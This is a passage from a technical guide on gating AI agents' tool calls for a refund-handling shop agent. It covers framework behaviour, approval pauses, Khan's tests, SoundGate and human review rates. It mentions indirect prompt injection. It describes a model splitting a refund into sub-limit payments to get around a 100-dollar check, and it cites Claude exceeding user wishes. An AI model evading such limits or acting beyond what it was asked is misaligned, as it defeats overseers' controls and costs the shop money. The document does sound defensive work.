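In Apple's framework, a developer may want one of these routes when the hook supports another. *Secure your app* (2026), a session at Apple's 2026 developer conference, presents `onToolCall` as a security control. Its example is an agent for an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, with a tool that orders tea and spends the user's money. The presenters worry about indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model will read, such as a calendar invitation. They recommend deterministic checks as a baseline because developers can audit them more easily, and they put the check for tea orders in `onToolCall`. The callback returns immediately for every other tool. For a tea order, it asks the user to confirm and throws an error if the user declines.

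If the callback throws, the framework does not run the tool. The callback runs before every tool call, so the presenters conclude that this one point in the code covers all of the agent's tools.

The session and Apple's written guide differ on what happens after a call is refused. The presenters said, "Control returns to the loop immediately," having just described a loop in which the model outputs an action, an executor runs it and the output goes back to the model. A developer watching would reasonably expect the model to learn of the refusal and carry on. According to the guide, however, the error goes to the code that called `respond` or `streamResponse`, so the turn is over. The two accounts would agree if "the loop" meant one that the developer writes around `respond`, but that isn't the loop the presenters described.

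Apple's other material supports the guide. According to Apple's *call(arguments:)*, if a tool itself throws an error, the framework wraps it in a `ToolCallError` and rethrows it where the app called `respond`. A second conference session, Apple's *Build agentic app experiences with the Foundation Models framework* (2026), recommends using this behavior to exit the loop. The developer gives the model a final-answer tool that throws, which aborts the tool calling and returns control to the app. This would not work if the framework passed the error to the model and continued.

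In *What is the proper way to intercept tool calls*, a developer on Apple's forum asked how to change, approve or reject tool calls. The accepted answer, from an iOS engineer named Ravi, was to put the check inside each tool's `call` method, where it can proceed, throw, or return a result that asks for confirmation. Tools that need the same check can share a small wrapper. Ravi also wrote that throwing lets the model retry, which conflicts with Apple's documentation, since the model never receives the error.

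Another reply pointed to `onToolCall` and the security session, and a follow-up post called this the official answer and said it should have been accepted. *Reply to What is the proper way to intercept tool calls*, a post from June 2026, objected that the callback can't stop one call without ending the whole turn, because an error in `onToolCall` propagates to `respond`. Finer control still requires wrapping the tools so that they return a failure the model can work with. The developer who wrote the post acknowledged that they might have missed an alternative and filed a suggestion with Apple (FB23092325).

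Apple's documentation supports the objection, since `onToolCall` can block a call only by throwing. The session's claim of full coverage holds for blocking, but a developer who wants the model to explain a refusal has to wrap the tool. As of August 2026, the latest entry in Apple's *Foundation Models updates* was from June, when the new profiles arrived, and the list included no change to `onToolCall`.

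The two techniques work together if they check different things. The callback can throw for any tool whose name isn't on a list of wrapped tools. If a colleague later registers the plain `IssueRefund` by mistake, the first call to it ends the turn with an error. This relies on the plain and wrapped versions having different names. The callback can't repeat the 100-dollar rule, because it runs first and would throw before `CheckedRefund` could return its polite refusal.

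Throwing also affects the transcript, the session's record of the conversation, which the framework uses to build the next request to the model. Apple's *Expanding generation with tool calling* explains that after a tool throws, the framework by default rolls the transcript back to its state before the request. An error from `onToolCall` presumably has the same effect, though that is worth testing. If the customer then asks what happened to the refund, the model has no record of the attempt and may well make the same call again. The rollback also doesn't undo what earlier tool calls did. If the agent emailed the customer earlier in the turn, the transcript no longer includes that email, so the agent may send it again.

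A developer can keep the record by setting `transcriptErrorHandlingPolicy` to `.preserveTranscript`. The last entry may then be incomplete, and the developer has to repair the transcript before using the session again. For failures the model can handle, Apple offers the simpler option of returning a short string such as "Cannot access the database."

### When the tool or the check breaks

Tools and the hooks that check them can also fail by accident. A payment provider may be down, or a hook may contain a bug. Frameworks differ a good deal in where they send these errors, so moving a check to another framework can change its behavior even if its logic stays the same.

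In LangChain's 1.0 releases, arguments that don't fit a tool's schema produce an error message for the model, while an exception from the tool's own code ends the run unless a layer catches it. If `refund_limit` crashes before it calls `handler`, the tool doesn't run and the exception passes to the outer layers. A general error handler there may turn the crash into a message that prompts the model to retry, which is harmless for the refund but hides the bug. It would be much worse if the error handler caught the exception and called the tool anyway.

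When a tool starts and then fails, Claude Code gives the model the error text and runs any `PostToolUseFailure` hooks, which can add advice. These hooks don't run for calls that a hook refused or that failed validation, so a team that wants to advise the model after a refusal has to include the advice in the refusal itself.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents around OpenAI's and other models, has tool guardrails that can reject a call with a message for the model or raise an exception that ends the run. In its early 2026 versions, the library by default turns an exception inside an ordinary function tool into a message requesting another try, which it sends to the model. A developer can change the message or let the exception end the run. Ravi's remark about retries would therefore have been correct for this library if the refund tool had refused the call by raising an exception.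 In Apple's framework, the same exception ends the customer's turn.

| Framework | The check refuses | The tool throws an exception | The check crashes | The check takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | A wrapped tool returns text to the model; `onToolCall` ends the request | The request ends | The request ends | The request waits |
| LangChain | The model receives a message | The run ends unless a layer catches the exception | The tool doesn't run, and the run ends unless a layer catches the exception | The run waits, unless the developer adds a time limit |
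| Claude Code | The model receives the reason | The model receives the error text | The call proceeds to the permission rules, unless `onFailure` is `block` | The same as for a crash, but a callback in the Agent SDK blocks the call |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The model receives a message, or the run ends | The model receives an error text by default | The run ends | The run waits, unless the developer adds a time limit |

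### Fail-open and fail-closed

A check that crashes or times out returns no verdict, so the framework must either let the call proceed (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults applies to refunds, since customers who receive too much money have no reason to complain. If the check fails open, an attacker who can't get it to approve a refund may still be able to make it crash or time out, perhaps with an enormous order number. Anthropic's Agent SDK similarly blocks a user's prompt when a callback inspecting it times out, because the callback may be "acting as a policy gate that must not fail open."

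There are also reasons for hooks to fail open. Developers use most hooks for tasks other than gating, such as running a style checker or adding a line to a log, and a typo in a logging script shouldn't prevent an agent from working. A fail-closed check can also trap an agent. Claude Code has a `Stop` event that runs when the agent has finished, and a hook there can send it back to work. Anthropic makes the fail-closed setting ineffective for this event because a broken hook that Claude can't repair would otherwise keep it working. Refusing a call can also cause harm, for example when the call would have stopped a parcel from going to the wrong address. Some research systems fail open too, including gates tested on an airline customer service benchmark.

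Neither default suits every tool, so the choice should depend on what the call does. The shop would do best to fail closed for `issue_refund` and `run_shell`, and to fail open for `look_up_order` if its only hook writes a log. In Claude Code, this means separate hook entries, each with its own `onFailure` value.

Failing open in Claude Code also doesn't always let the tool run, because the normal permission rules may still require the user's approval. In sessions that can't show a prompt, Claude Code denies a call that needs permission if no hook returns a decision. The risk from a fail-open hook therefore depends on what those rules already allow.

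Even with `onFailure` set to `block`, which also covers invalid JSON, some mistakes still get through:

- If a script prints the word "denied" as plain text and exits with code 0, Claude Code counts neither a refusal nor a failure, and the call continues.
- The setting works only for command and HTTP hooks. A hook can also call a tool on an MCP server, and if that server is disconnected, the agent's call goes ahead.
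- On Windows without Git Bash, a failing command hook can block a call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Installing Git for Windows can turn the same hook into one that fails open. Anyone who tested such a hook before the installation would have reason to think it was safe.

The timeout should also suit the check. If a fail-closed refund check hangs, the default timeout would keep the customer waiting ten minutes for a refusal. The check only compares two numbers, which should take well under a second, so a limit of a few seconds is generous.

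### Wording a refusal

The text of a refusal result influences what the model does next. "Error" on its own suggests a temporary fault, and the obvious response to a temporary fault is to repeat the call. A useful refusal states whether the tool ran, why not, whether repeating the call could help, and what the customer can do instead. The shop needs at least two versions:

```text
This call was not run because refunds above $100 need a supervisor's approval.
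No money has moved. Repeating the same call will result in the same refusal.
Customers can reach a supervisor at 555-0100.
```

Not run: the refund check is not responding.
No money has moved. The same call may work in a few minutes.
```

The second version is for a check that failed closed. Without it, the model might tell the customer that a 60-dollar refund is against the rules when a script has crashed.

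Claude Code makes a similar distinction in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions that would otherwise need a person's permission. If the classifier denies a call, a hook on the `PermissionDenied` event can tell the model it may retry, but this doesn't reverse the denial. If the classifier's answer was unreadable, Claude Code ignores the hook's permission to retry, because its own rejection message already includes instructions on whether to try later or move on.

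Naming the limit in the explanation can help a model get around it. A model that knows refunds above 100 dollars need approval can pay 240 dollars as two refunds of 100 and one of 40. It may do this without malice, since splitting a payment looks like a reasonable way to help a customer. Leaving the number out would make the explanation worse and would only slow the model down, because it could find the limit by trying smaller amounts. The check should add up all refunds for an order and compare the total with 100 dollars.

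The sample texts are phrased as statements of fact, not orders. Anthropic recommends this for any context that hooks add to a conversation, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection. Claude may then report the text to the user instead of using it. A refusal also comes from outside the conversation and could plausibly cause the same reaction, though the advice isn't specifically about refusals.

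If a Claude Code script blocks a call with exit code 2, Claude receives the script's error output, preceded by the event name, the tool name and the hook's command. A script that prints a JSON decision can supply its own reason, which is better for an agent that talks to customers. Any visible refusal also conveys information, so *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) treats attackers who can see refused requests separately from those who see only permitted calls.

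### Repeated attempts

Even after a clear refusal, the model may repeat the call, try other arguments or switch to another tool with the same effect. Each attempt requires another request to the model, which was part of the delay that Palumbo and colleagues measured with FORGE. A check that returns the same verdict every time will keep the money safe, but the customer may wait through a dozen refused attempts.

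OpenAI's Agents SDK has a built-in cap on the number of turns in a run and raises an exception when the agent exceeds it. Claude Code caps particular loops. If a hook blocks a sub-agent from delivering its report, Claude Code tells the sub-agent to try again at most three times. According to Anthropic, `Stop` hooks can prolong a turn at most eight consecutive times by default. That count restarts whenever Claude calls a tool, so it can't replace a limit on refused refunds.

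A general cap on turns ends the run with an error, and it may do so in the middle of useful work. Counting refusals is more precise. In Apple's framework, a developer can store the count in the session and use it to change the tool-calling mode, a setting that allows, requires or forbids tool calls:

```swift
extension SessionPropertyValues {
    @SessionPropertyEntry
    var refusals: Int = 0
}

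struct SupportProfile: LanguageModelSession.DynamicProfile {
    @SessionProperty(\.refusals)
    var refusals

    var body: some LanguageModelSession.DynamicProfile {
        Profile {
            LookUpOrder()
            CheckedRefund()
        }
        .toolCallingMode(refusals < 2 ? .allowed : .disallowed)
        .onPrompt { refusals = 0 }
    }
}
```

`CheckedRefund` adds one to `refusals` whenever it turns down a refund. The framework reevaluates the profile before each request to the model, so after two refusals the next request forbids tool calls and the model has to answer in text. The model ends the turn with an explanation, and the application doesn't have to handle an error. The `onPrompt` callback resets the count when the customer writes again.

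In `required` mode, the model can only call tools, so a refusal returned as a tool result leads to another call, and then another. Apple tells developers to provide an exit, either by changing the mode or by throwing an error from a tool. An agent that represents every action as a tool call, including its final answer, needs such an exit before developers add a check that returns refusals as results.

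Removing the refund tool from the session after a refusal would also stop further attempts. But Apple warns that changing the tools usually invalidates the cache of earlier computation, which slows the next response. It can also confuse the model, because the transcript would still contain calls to a tool that no longer exists.

### Parallel calls when one is refused

If a tool call in the conversation has no matching result, the model provider's interface rejects the next request, and the conversation is stuck until somebody repairs it. The cause is often an error rather than a refusal. For example, an application saves the model's reply, then a hook throws an exception, and the saved conversation ends with a call that has no result. When the customer writes again, the application sends this history and gets an error unrelated to the new message. Apple's rollback avoids the problem by deleting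 the whole exchange. In other frameworks, the code that catches the exception should add an error result for each unanswered call before saving anything.

Parallel calls make this harder. If the 240-dollar refund (`toolu_07`) arrives together with the email announcing it (`toolu_08`), a check such as LangChain's `after_model` hook has to decide on both calls before either runs. The model then receives two results:

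```json
[
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_07",
    "is_error": true,
    "content": "Not run: refunds above $100 need a supervisor. No money has moved."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_result",
    "tool_use_id": "toolu_08",
    "is_error": true,
    "content": "Not run: this email announced a refund that did not go through."
  }
]
```

Refusing the whole batch is the easiest rule to write, and it is safe as long as the refusal messages list the calls the model can repeat. However, it wastes a turn if the other call was only an order lookup. Letting lookups run and refusing everything else is a fair compromise for an agent with few tools.

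Throwing an error gives the least control over a batch of tool calls. Apple's framework may run several tools at the same time, so one tool may already have sent an email when the refund tool throws. The request then ends, the transcript rolls back, and neither the model nor the application has a result recording that the email was sent.

In Claude Code, each `PreToolUse` hook receives a single call, so the email hook's input doesn't show whether another hook has refused the refund. `PostToolBatch` runs once after all the calls in a batch have finished or failed, and before the next request to the model. A hook on this event receives every call with its result, and can add a note that the customer has received a false announcement or stop the agent. The note lets the model send a correction, but the original email has already been sent.

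The shop can avoid most of this by making the email tool require a `refund_id` for any email about a refund. If only a completed refund returns that identifier, the model has to wait for the refund's result before it can write the email. The tool should also check the identifier against the shop's records, since a model can invent one.

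## Holding a call for human approval while other calls run

The shop's full rule is to hold a refund above 100 dollars until a supervisor decides. The supervisor may take twelve minutes or a whole weekend, and the server may restart before then, so the framework has to save the run and stop it rather than keep a function waiting, then resume the run when the answer arrives. Other calls from the same turn may take effect before the supervisor decides.

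### Pausing a refund and resuming it

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a ready-made approval middleware. It builds on LangGraph, a lower-level library from the same company that runs an agent as a graph of steps. The shop could configure it like this:

```python
def above_limit(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount_usd"] > 100

agent = create_agent(
    model=model,
    tools=[look_up_order, send_email, issue_refund],
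    middleware=[HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
        interrupt_on={
            "issue_refund": {
                "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"],
                "when": above_limit,
            },
        },
    )],
    checkpointer=checkpointer,
)
```

When the model requests the 240-dollar refund, the middleware raises an interrupt, which stops the run. The checkpointer saves the run's state under a thread ID that the application supplies. LangChain also has an in-memory checkpointer, but it is meant for testing, since a restart would lose the pending refund.

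The application receives the interrupt instead of a finished reply. The interrupt contains the tool's name, the arguments, a description and the permitted decisions. The application has to present the call in a form a supervisor can judge, for example by showing the order, the amount and the customer's complaint, and later resume the same thread with the supervisor's decision. `approve` runs the call as the model wrote it. `edit` runs it with changed arguments, so the supervisor could lower 240 dollars to 120. The Python version then adds a note before the tool's output with the call that ran and an instruction not to repeat the original. `reject` skips the tool and gives the model a refusal result with the supervisor's reason.

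A fourth decision, `respond`, returns the reviewer's own text as the tool's output. It is meant for tools that only ask a person something. The configuration above omits it because the model receives the text as a successful result. If a supervisor typed "not this time", the model could proceed as if the refund had gone through.

The `when` function limits the pauses to large refunds, but it runs again when the agent resumes. If it returns `False` the second time, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. `above_limit` avoids this problem because it depends only on the call's arguments. If it read the limit from a settings table instead, a manager could raise the limit to 300 dollars while the refund was waiting, and the customer would get the money even if the supervisor rejected the refund.

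### One interrupt per turn or one per call

Sibling calls are tool calls that the model issues in the same turn, or that the framework runs in the same step. In the earlier example, the model requested a refund and the email announcing it in the same turn. In LangChain's default batched mode, the middleware examines the whole turn before any tool starts and raises one interrupt that lists every call needing review. The email doesn't need review, but it still waits because no tool runs until the interrupt ends. The application answers with a list of decisions in the same order as the requests, so a bug that reorders the list would apply the supervisor's approval to the wrong call.

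In the newer per-call mode, each call that needs review raises its own interrupt as it starts, and the application answers by interrupt ID, so a reviewer can decide on one call and leave another pending. Each interrupt also carries a schema of acceptable answers, and LangGraph checks the answer against it and rejects a mismatch before saving anything. A reviewer can edit a call's arguments but, unlike in batched mode, can't switch to a different tool. LangChain recommends per-call mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. In JavaScript it requires version 1.5.18.

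Per-call mode also runs calls that need no review without waiting for the others to be approved. In LangChain's example, the model calls three tools in one turn, and the one that only reads a table runs right away while the other two wait. This is an improvement for a read, but in the shop the call without review is `send_email`, so the customer would receive the announcement while the supervisor was still considering the refund. Once the default changes, a team could get this behavior just by upgrading.

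If the application answers several pending calls together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run while their interrupts still appear as pending. Answering those interrupts again runs the tools a second time. For refunds, it is simplest to send one answer at a time.

### Six frameworks under test

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the features that frameworks provide for stopping an agent also stop its effects. An operator would reasonably expect four things:

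- No effect that requires approval lands between the pause and the decision.
- A rejected effect never happens.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an effect.
- Nothing lands after the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout.

Each test ran a small workflow of ordinary functions, without a language model. One function added a line to a log when a real tool would have done something irreversible, such as submitting an email for delivery. Khan defined each failure before running the test, then compared the log with the time of the pause, cancellation or timeout. The results were the same in at least three separate environments.

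| Framework and version | Sibling's effect lands during the pause | Resuming repeats an effect | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread; no in asynchronous code | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no in asynchronous code | Yes |
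| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread; no in asynchronous code | No; it refuses to set a timeout on a synchronous tool |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Not applicable | Not tested | Yes | The caller waits past the deadline, and the effect lands |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in asynchronous code | Yes |

CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause to test. In the other five frameworks, the approval paused only its own branch while the sibling call's effect went ahead, and a later rejection could not undo that effect. The effect happens before the framework returns control to any code that could deliver a decision, so a faster supervisor wouldn't help. Khan also built a LangGraph example with a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

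Both versions of LangGraph resume a paused node, a single function in the graph, by restarting it from its first line, so any effects before the pause repeat. If a node emails the customer that the refund is under review and then asks for approval, the customer gets that email twice. LangGraph's documentation describes this behavior. Putting the effect after the approval or in a separate node prevents the repeat.

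Whether cancellation stops a running tool depends on how the tool is written. Python can interrupt asynchronous code at the points where it waits, but it can't stop a blocking function on a worker thread. A refund tool that uses a blocking payment library may therefore pay the customer after an operator has cancelled the run. In Node, even asynchronous code kept running after cancellation.

The timeout results should count less against the Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework because they had no built-in timeout for a run. Khan imposed a deadline from the surrounding program, as their users would have to do. Khan calls the results a mismatch between what operators expect and what the frameworks deliver, and leaves open whether each case is a bug or a design choice. These libraries change quickly, so a team should run similar tests on the version it has installed.

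To find out which effects happen during an approval pause, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with three to eight nodes and one approval each. LangGraph runs all the nodes that are ready in one step and waits for them to finish before starting the next step. Effects in the same step as the approval happened during the pause in all 577 cases. Effects in later steps on other branches never did (0 of 331), nor did effects that came after the approval on its own branch (0 of 363). In LangGraph, the shop can therefore keep the email from going out during the pause by moving it to a later step. Putting it after the refund on the same branch is safer, because the workflow can skip it if the supervisor says no.

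### How often models make the calls together

Another call can take effect while one awaits approval only if the model or the developer's graph puts the two side by side. Khan gave several models ten short tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and ran each task 100 times. Among runs that used the consequential tool, GPT-4o called it alongside a read-only tool in 14 percent, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent and DeepSeek V4-flash in none. The rates depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task but never in a transfer task, where Claude combined them in 34 of 100 runs.

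The service that carried the requests also mattered. Llama, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 almost never made parallel calls through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. They didn't combine calls even when Khan removed the consequential tool and left only two harmless lookups. Khan therefore didn't treat the low rates as a sign of caution, and retested the three model families through other providers.

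For the live test, Khan connected models to an unmodified LangGraph runtime and used three tasks that had often produced parallel calls. The effect landed during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

| Model | Runs in which the effect landed during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |

The effect escaped whenever a model made the calls together. It escaped in none of the 1,200 runs with an external gate. GPT-4o produced similar results on LlamaIndex (121 of 300) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

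The live test confirms that real models produce parallel calls and that the framework won't make one branch wait for another. The 18 percent figure is not the failure rate of an ordinary approval on a refund, because the other calls in these turns were lookups and Khan's graph put the approval on one branch and the consequential effect on another. An approval attached directly to the consequential call would presumably have let only a lookup through.

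Khan also tested GPT-4o and Claude on tasks written by someone else, taken from τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used for FORGE. Both models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential call also contained a read-only call. GPT-4o made two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did.

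The refund and its email are a less reassuring case, because they are separate actions that belong together. Khan wrote five tasks of this kind, such as deploying a program and notifying the team. GPT-4o issued both actions in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose the tasks because they required two actions, so the 100 percent rate does not apply to tasks in general, but such tasks are common. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes. The models in these tests are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, which may behave differently.

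Public bug reports partly support this account. Khan found 13 direct reports of such failures across the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Some described repeated work or cancelled runs that kept going. None described another call taking effect while someone was deciding whether to approve the held one, though an operator may never notice this.

### The refund and the email, minute by minute

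The table follows the same two calls under three designs. The supervisor rejects the refund in each.

| Time | The sibling runs during the pause | The whole turn waits | Each effect needs its own release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The model requests the refund and the email | The model requests the refund and the email | The model requests the refund and the email |
| 9:00:01 | The refund waits and the email goes out | Both calls wait | The gate holds both effects |
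| 9:04 | The customer reads that 240 dollars are on the way | The customer has no news | The customer has no news |
| 9:12 | The supervisor rejects the refund | The supervisor rejects the refund, and the email goes out | The supervisor rejects both |
| 9:13 | The model has to send a correction | The model has to send a correction | The model explains the refusal |

Making the whole turn wait delays the false email but doesn't prevent it. In LangChain's batched mode, a rejected refund is skipped, but the email presumably still runs when the agent resumes because nobody rejected it. Holding each effect separately helps only if the shop has marked the email as needing approval too; otherwise the gate releases it at once. The `refund_id` requirement from the previous section removes the problem under all three designs, since the model can't write the email until a refund has gone through.

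Khan argues that a framework has only three options if it runs branches in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch. It can let an effect on a neighboring branch go ahead without waiting for the decision, in which case the effect can land during the pause. To make effects wait, the framework's scheduler can serialize them, which gives up running them in parallel, or a separate component can hold each effect until it has a decision. That component could be part of the framework or run outside it.

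Khan found that none of the tested frameworks serialized effects around an approval. LangChain's batched middleware, which the tests didn't cover, appears to do so within one model turn. The time lost to serializing would hardly matter for an agent with three tools, but it matters more in a graph with many long branches, where an approval on one would hold up all the others.

### SoundGate and its conditions

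Khan's own solution is SoundGate, the external gate from the live test. It is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything irreversible, a wrapper of about 20 lines sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the effect, and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the effect.
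2. If the gate has already released this effect in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If somebody has rejected the effect, refuse it.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it. Otherwise release it.

The wrapper performs the effect only after a release. LangGraph may still start the email function during the pause, but the function can't send anything until the supervisor has approved it. Lookups don't go through the gate, so they continue. In Khan's tests, SoundGate stopped every failure in the table of frameworks. For CrewAI, those failures were the effects after cancellation and timeout. To check that SoundGate didn't stop legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approvals. The gate released all 20 changes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

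This assumes complete mediation, so a tool that somebody forgot to wrap is unprotected. The wrapper must also refuse the effect if it can't reach the gate. SoundGate requires each decision to carry a code computed with a secret key, because otherwise anyone who could send the gate an approval could release a refund. Khan also proved properties of a model of the gate's logic and tested the real program against that model. That work uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same effect twice.

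The gate can't recall a payment it has released or stop a cancelled tool from continuing to compute. If a payment takes two steps, such as reserving the money and then collecting it, each step needs its own release, and rejecting the second leaves the reservation in place.

Khan tested Temporal, a well-known example of the durable-execution engines that many engineers would suggest instead. Such an engine records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Temporal fixed the repeated effects, because when a program resumes, it returns the recorded result of a completed step instead of running the step again. But a sibling call's effect still landed during the approval pause, and effects still landed after timeouts. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to Temporal. These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation, which doesn't imply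 that waiting in one branch stops the others. A team using Temporal for its agents would still have to decide which effects wait for an approval.

### Preventing duplicate refunds

SoundGate's rule against duplicates depends on an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same whenever software repeats the same action. The receiver can then recognize the repeat. The difficulty is choosing a key that stays the same for a repeat and differs for a new refund. Khan describes three sources:

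- **A name chosen by the developer**, such as `refund:A-1042`. It survives a restart of the node. However, the customer may be entitled to a second partial refund on the same order, and the gate would refuse that as a duplicate if it came in the same run.
- **A hash of the arguments**, a short code computed from them. Restarting the node produces the same arguments and therefore the same hash. If the framework asks the model again, however, the model may word a `reason` field differently, and the repeat would look like a new refund.
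- **The framework's call identifier**, such as `toolu_07`. This works only if the framework keeps the identifier when it repeats the call, which a developer should test.

SoundGate detects duplicates only within one run. If the customer writes again the next day and the application starts a new run, SoundGate accepts the same key again. Payment providers usually treat keys as unique across all requests, so the shop should also send its provider a key and record every refund with the order.

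An approval can also cause a duplicate call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found five agent frameworks in which an approved action runs twice if somebody restores an earlier saved state and resumes it. The approvals have no expiry date or single-use number, so the restored run treats the old approval as new. Restoring a backup after a server failure could therefore pay a refund again.

### When something changes before the payment

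Suppose that while the coffee-machine refund is waiting, a colleague refunds the same order through the shop's web form. At 9:12 the supervisor approves the agent's request, which was correct at 9:00, and the customer receives 480 dollars. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The facts change between the check and the action that relies on it, and waiting for human approval makes that gap far longer than usual.

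*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an invalid commit as an effect that becomes permanent although the current state no longer authorizes it. The state includes the agent's permissions, the policy in force and whether somebody has already used the approval. The paper measures how often a check lets effects through when the state is invalid and how often it does so when the state is valid. Both measurements are necessary because a check that blocked every effect would score perfectly on the first.

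A call can also change after it is approved. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, the OpenAI Agents SDK ties an approval to the exact arguments and rejects a resumed run if they differ. LangGraph and Agno, another agent framework, run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Anyone who can edit that state could change an amount from $240 to $2,400 after a supervisor approves it. In CrewAI, a later hook can alter arguments that an earlier hook approved, which is another form of the ordering problem described in the section on middleware.

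A tool may change while a call to it is held, even if the arguments stay the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) points out that an MCP call contains a name and arguments but not the version of the code behind the name. If the shop releases a new `issue_refund` at 9:05 that also cancels the order, the call still fits the schema at 9:12 but no longer does what the supervisor approved.

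*From Approval to Execution* (2026) recommends tying an approval to the action that will actually run, and not only to the record that came before it. In the paper's tests, five such controls prevented 60 effects that went beyond what somebody had approved. For the shop, this means that the code that pays the money should check the approval itself:

```python
def digest(order, amount_usd):
    facts = ["issue_refund", TOOL_VERSION, order.id,
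             amount_usd, order.refunded_usd]
    return hashlib.sha256(json.dumps(facts).encode()).hexdigest()

def pay_refund(order_id, amount_usd, approval_id):
    approval = approvals.find_approved(approval_id)
    with orders.lock(order_id) as order:
        if approval is None or approval.digest != digest(order, amount_usd):
            return "Not run: no valid approval for this exact refund."
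        payments.refund(order.id, amount_usd,
                        idempotency_key=approval.id)
        order.refunded_usd += amount_usd
        return f"Refunded ${amount_usd}."
```

The page where the supervisor approves the refund computes the same digest from what it displays and stores the digest in the shop's database, where the agent can't edit it. If the amount, the tool's version or the total already refunded has changed by 9:12, the digests differ and the refund isn't issued. The lock prevents a second refund between the check and the payment, provided the web form uses it too. If the server crashes after the payment but before it saves the new total, a retry sends the same idempotency key, and the provider pays only once.

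The digest covers only the facts that somebody thought to include. It also doesn't prevent the page from showing the supervisor the wrong amount. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that every framework with structured arguments leaves the display to the developer, so the page should show the stored arguments rather than the model's description of them.

### Letting the agent continue while its effects wait

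Pausing the agent wastes time if most of its remaining work doesn't depend on the decision. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that holds an agent's effects while the agent keeps working. The system is meant to contain agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions, but the technique also suits ordinary approvals.

KAIROS runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks everything that leaves it, whether a tool call or a script caused it. A written policy releases or refuses an effect, or defers it to a reviewer, which can be a person or a language model. What happens to a deferred effect depends on its type:

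- A change to a file goes into a temporary copy that only the agent can use.
- A web request that changes something waits at the boundary, and the agent receives a stand-in reply so that it can continue.
- A web request that fetches information can't wait in this way, because the agent needs the real answer. The reviewer has to decide before KAIROS sends it.

If the reviewer releases the held effects, KAIROS applies the file changes and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards them. It can't remove anything from the model's conversation, which may still contain a stand-in reply reporting success, so it notifies the agent that the discarded effects never happened.

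In the shop, KAIROS could hold the refund while the agent looks up the warranty. The email would have to wait, because the current version settles any held effect before it allows another request that changes something. It also settles them before the task ends. Holding calls therefore helps little in a short customer conversation, but it could help much more when an agent works on a program for hours.

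Hempel and colleagues tested the approach on simulated tasks, with a language model as the reviewer. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed 85.1 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 42.7 percent when KAIROS refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, the success rate fell to 90 percent of its usual level for tasks that continued past one held effect, and to 62 percent for tasks that continued past two or more. The reviewing model answered immediately, so the tests didn't measure how well an agent copes when a person takes twelve minutes to answer.

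### How carefully people review requests

A pause protects the shop only if the supervisor reads the request. The best published figures on approval rates come from Claude Code, where developers approve commands as they work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent by August 2026.

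Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company run a study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

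Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own projects might do better. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

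In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Often it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

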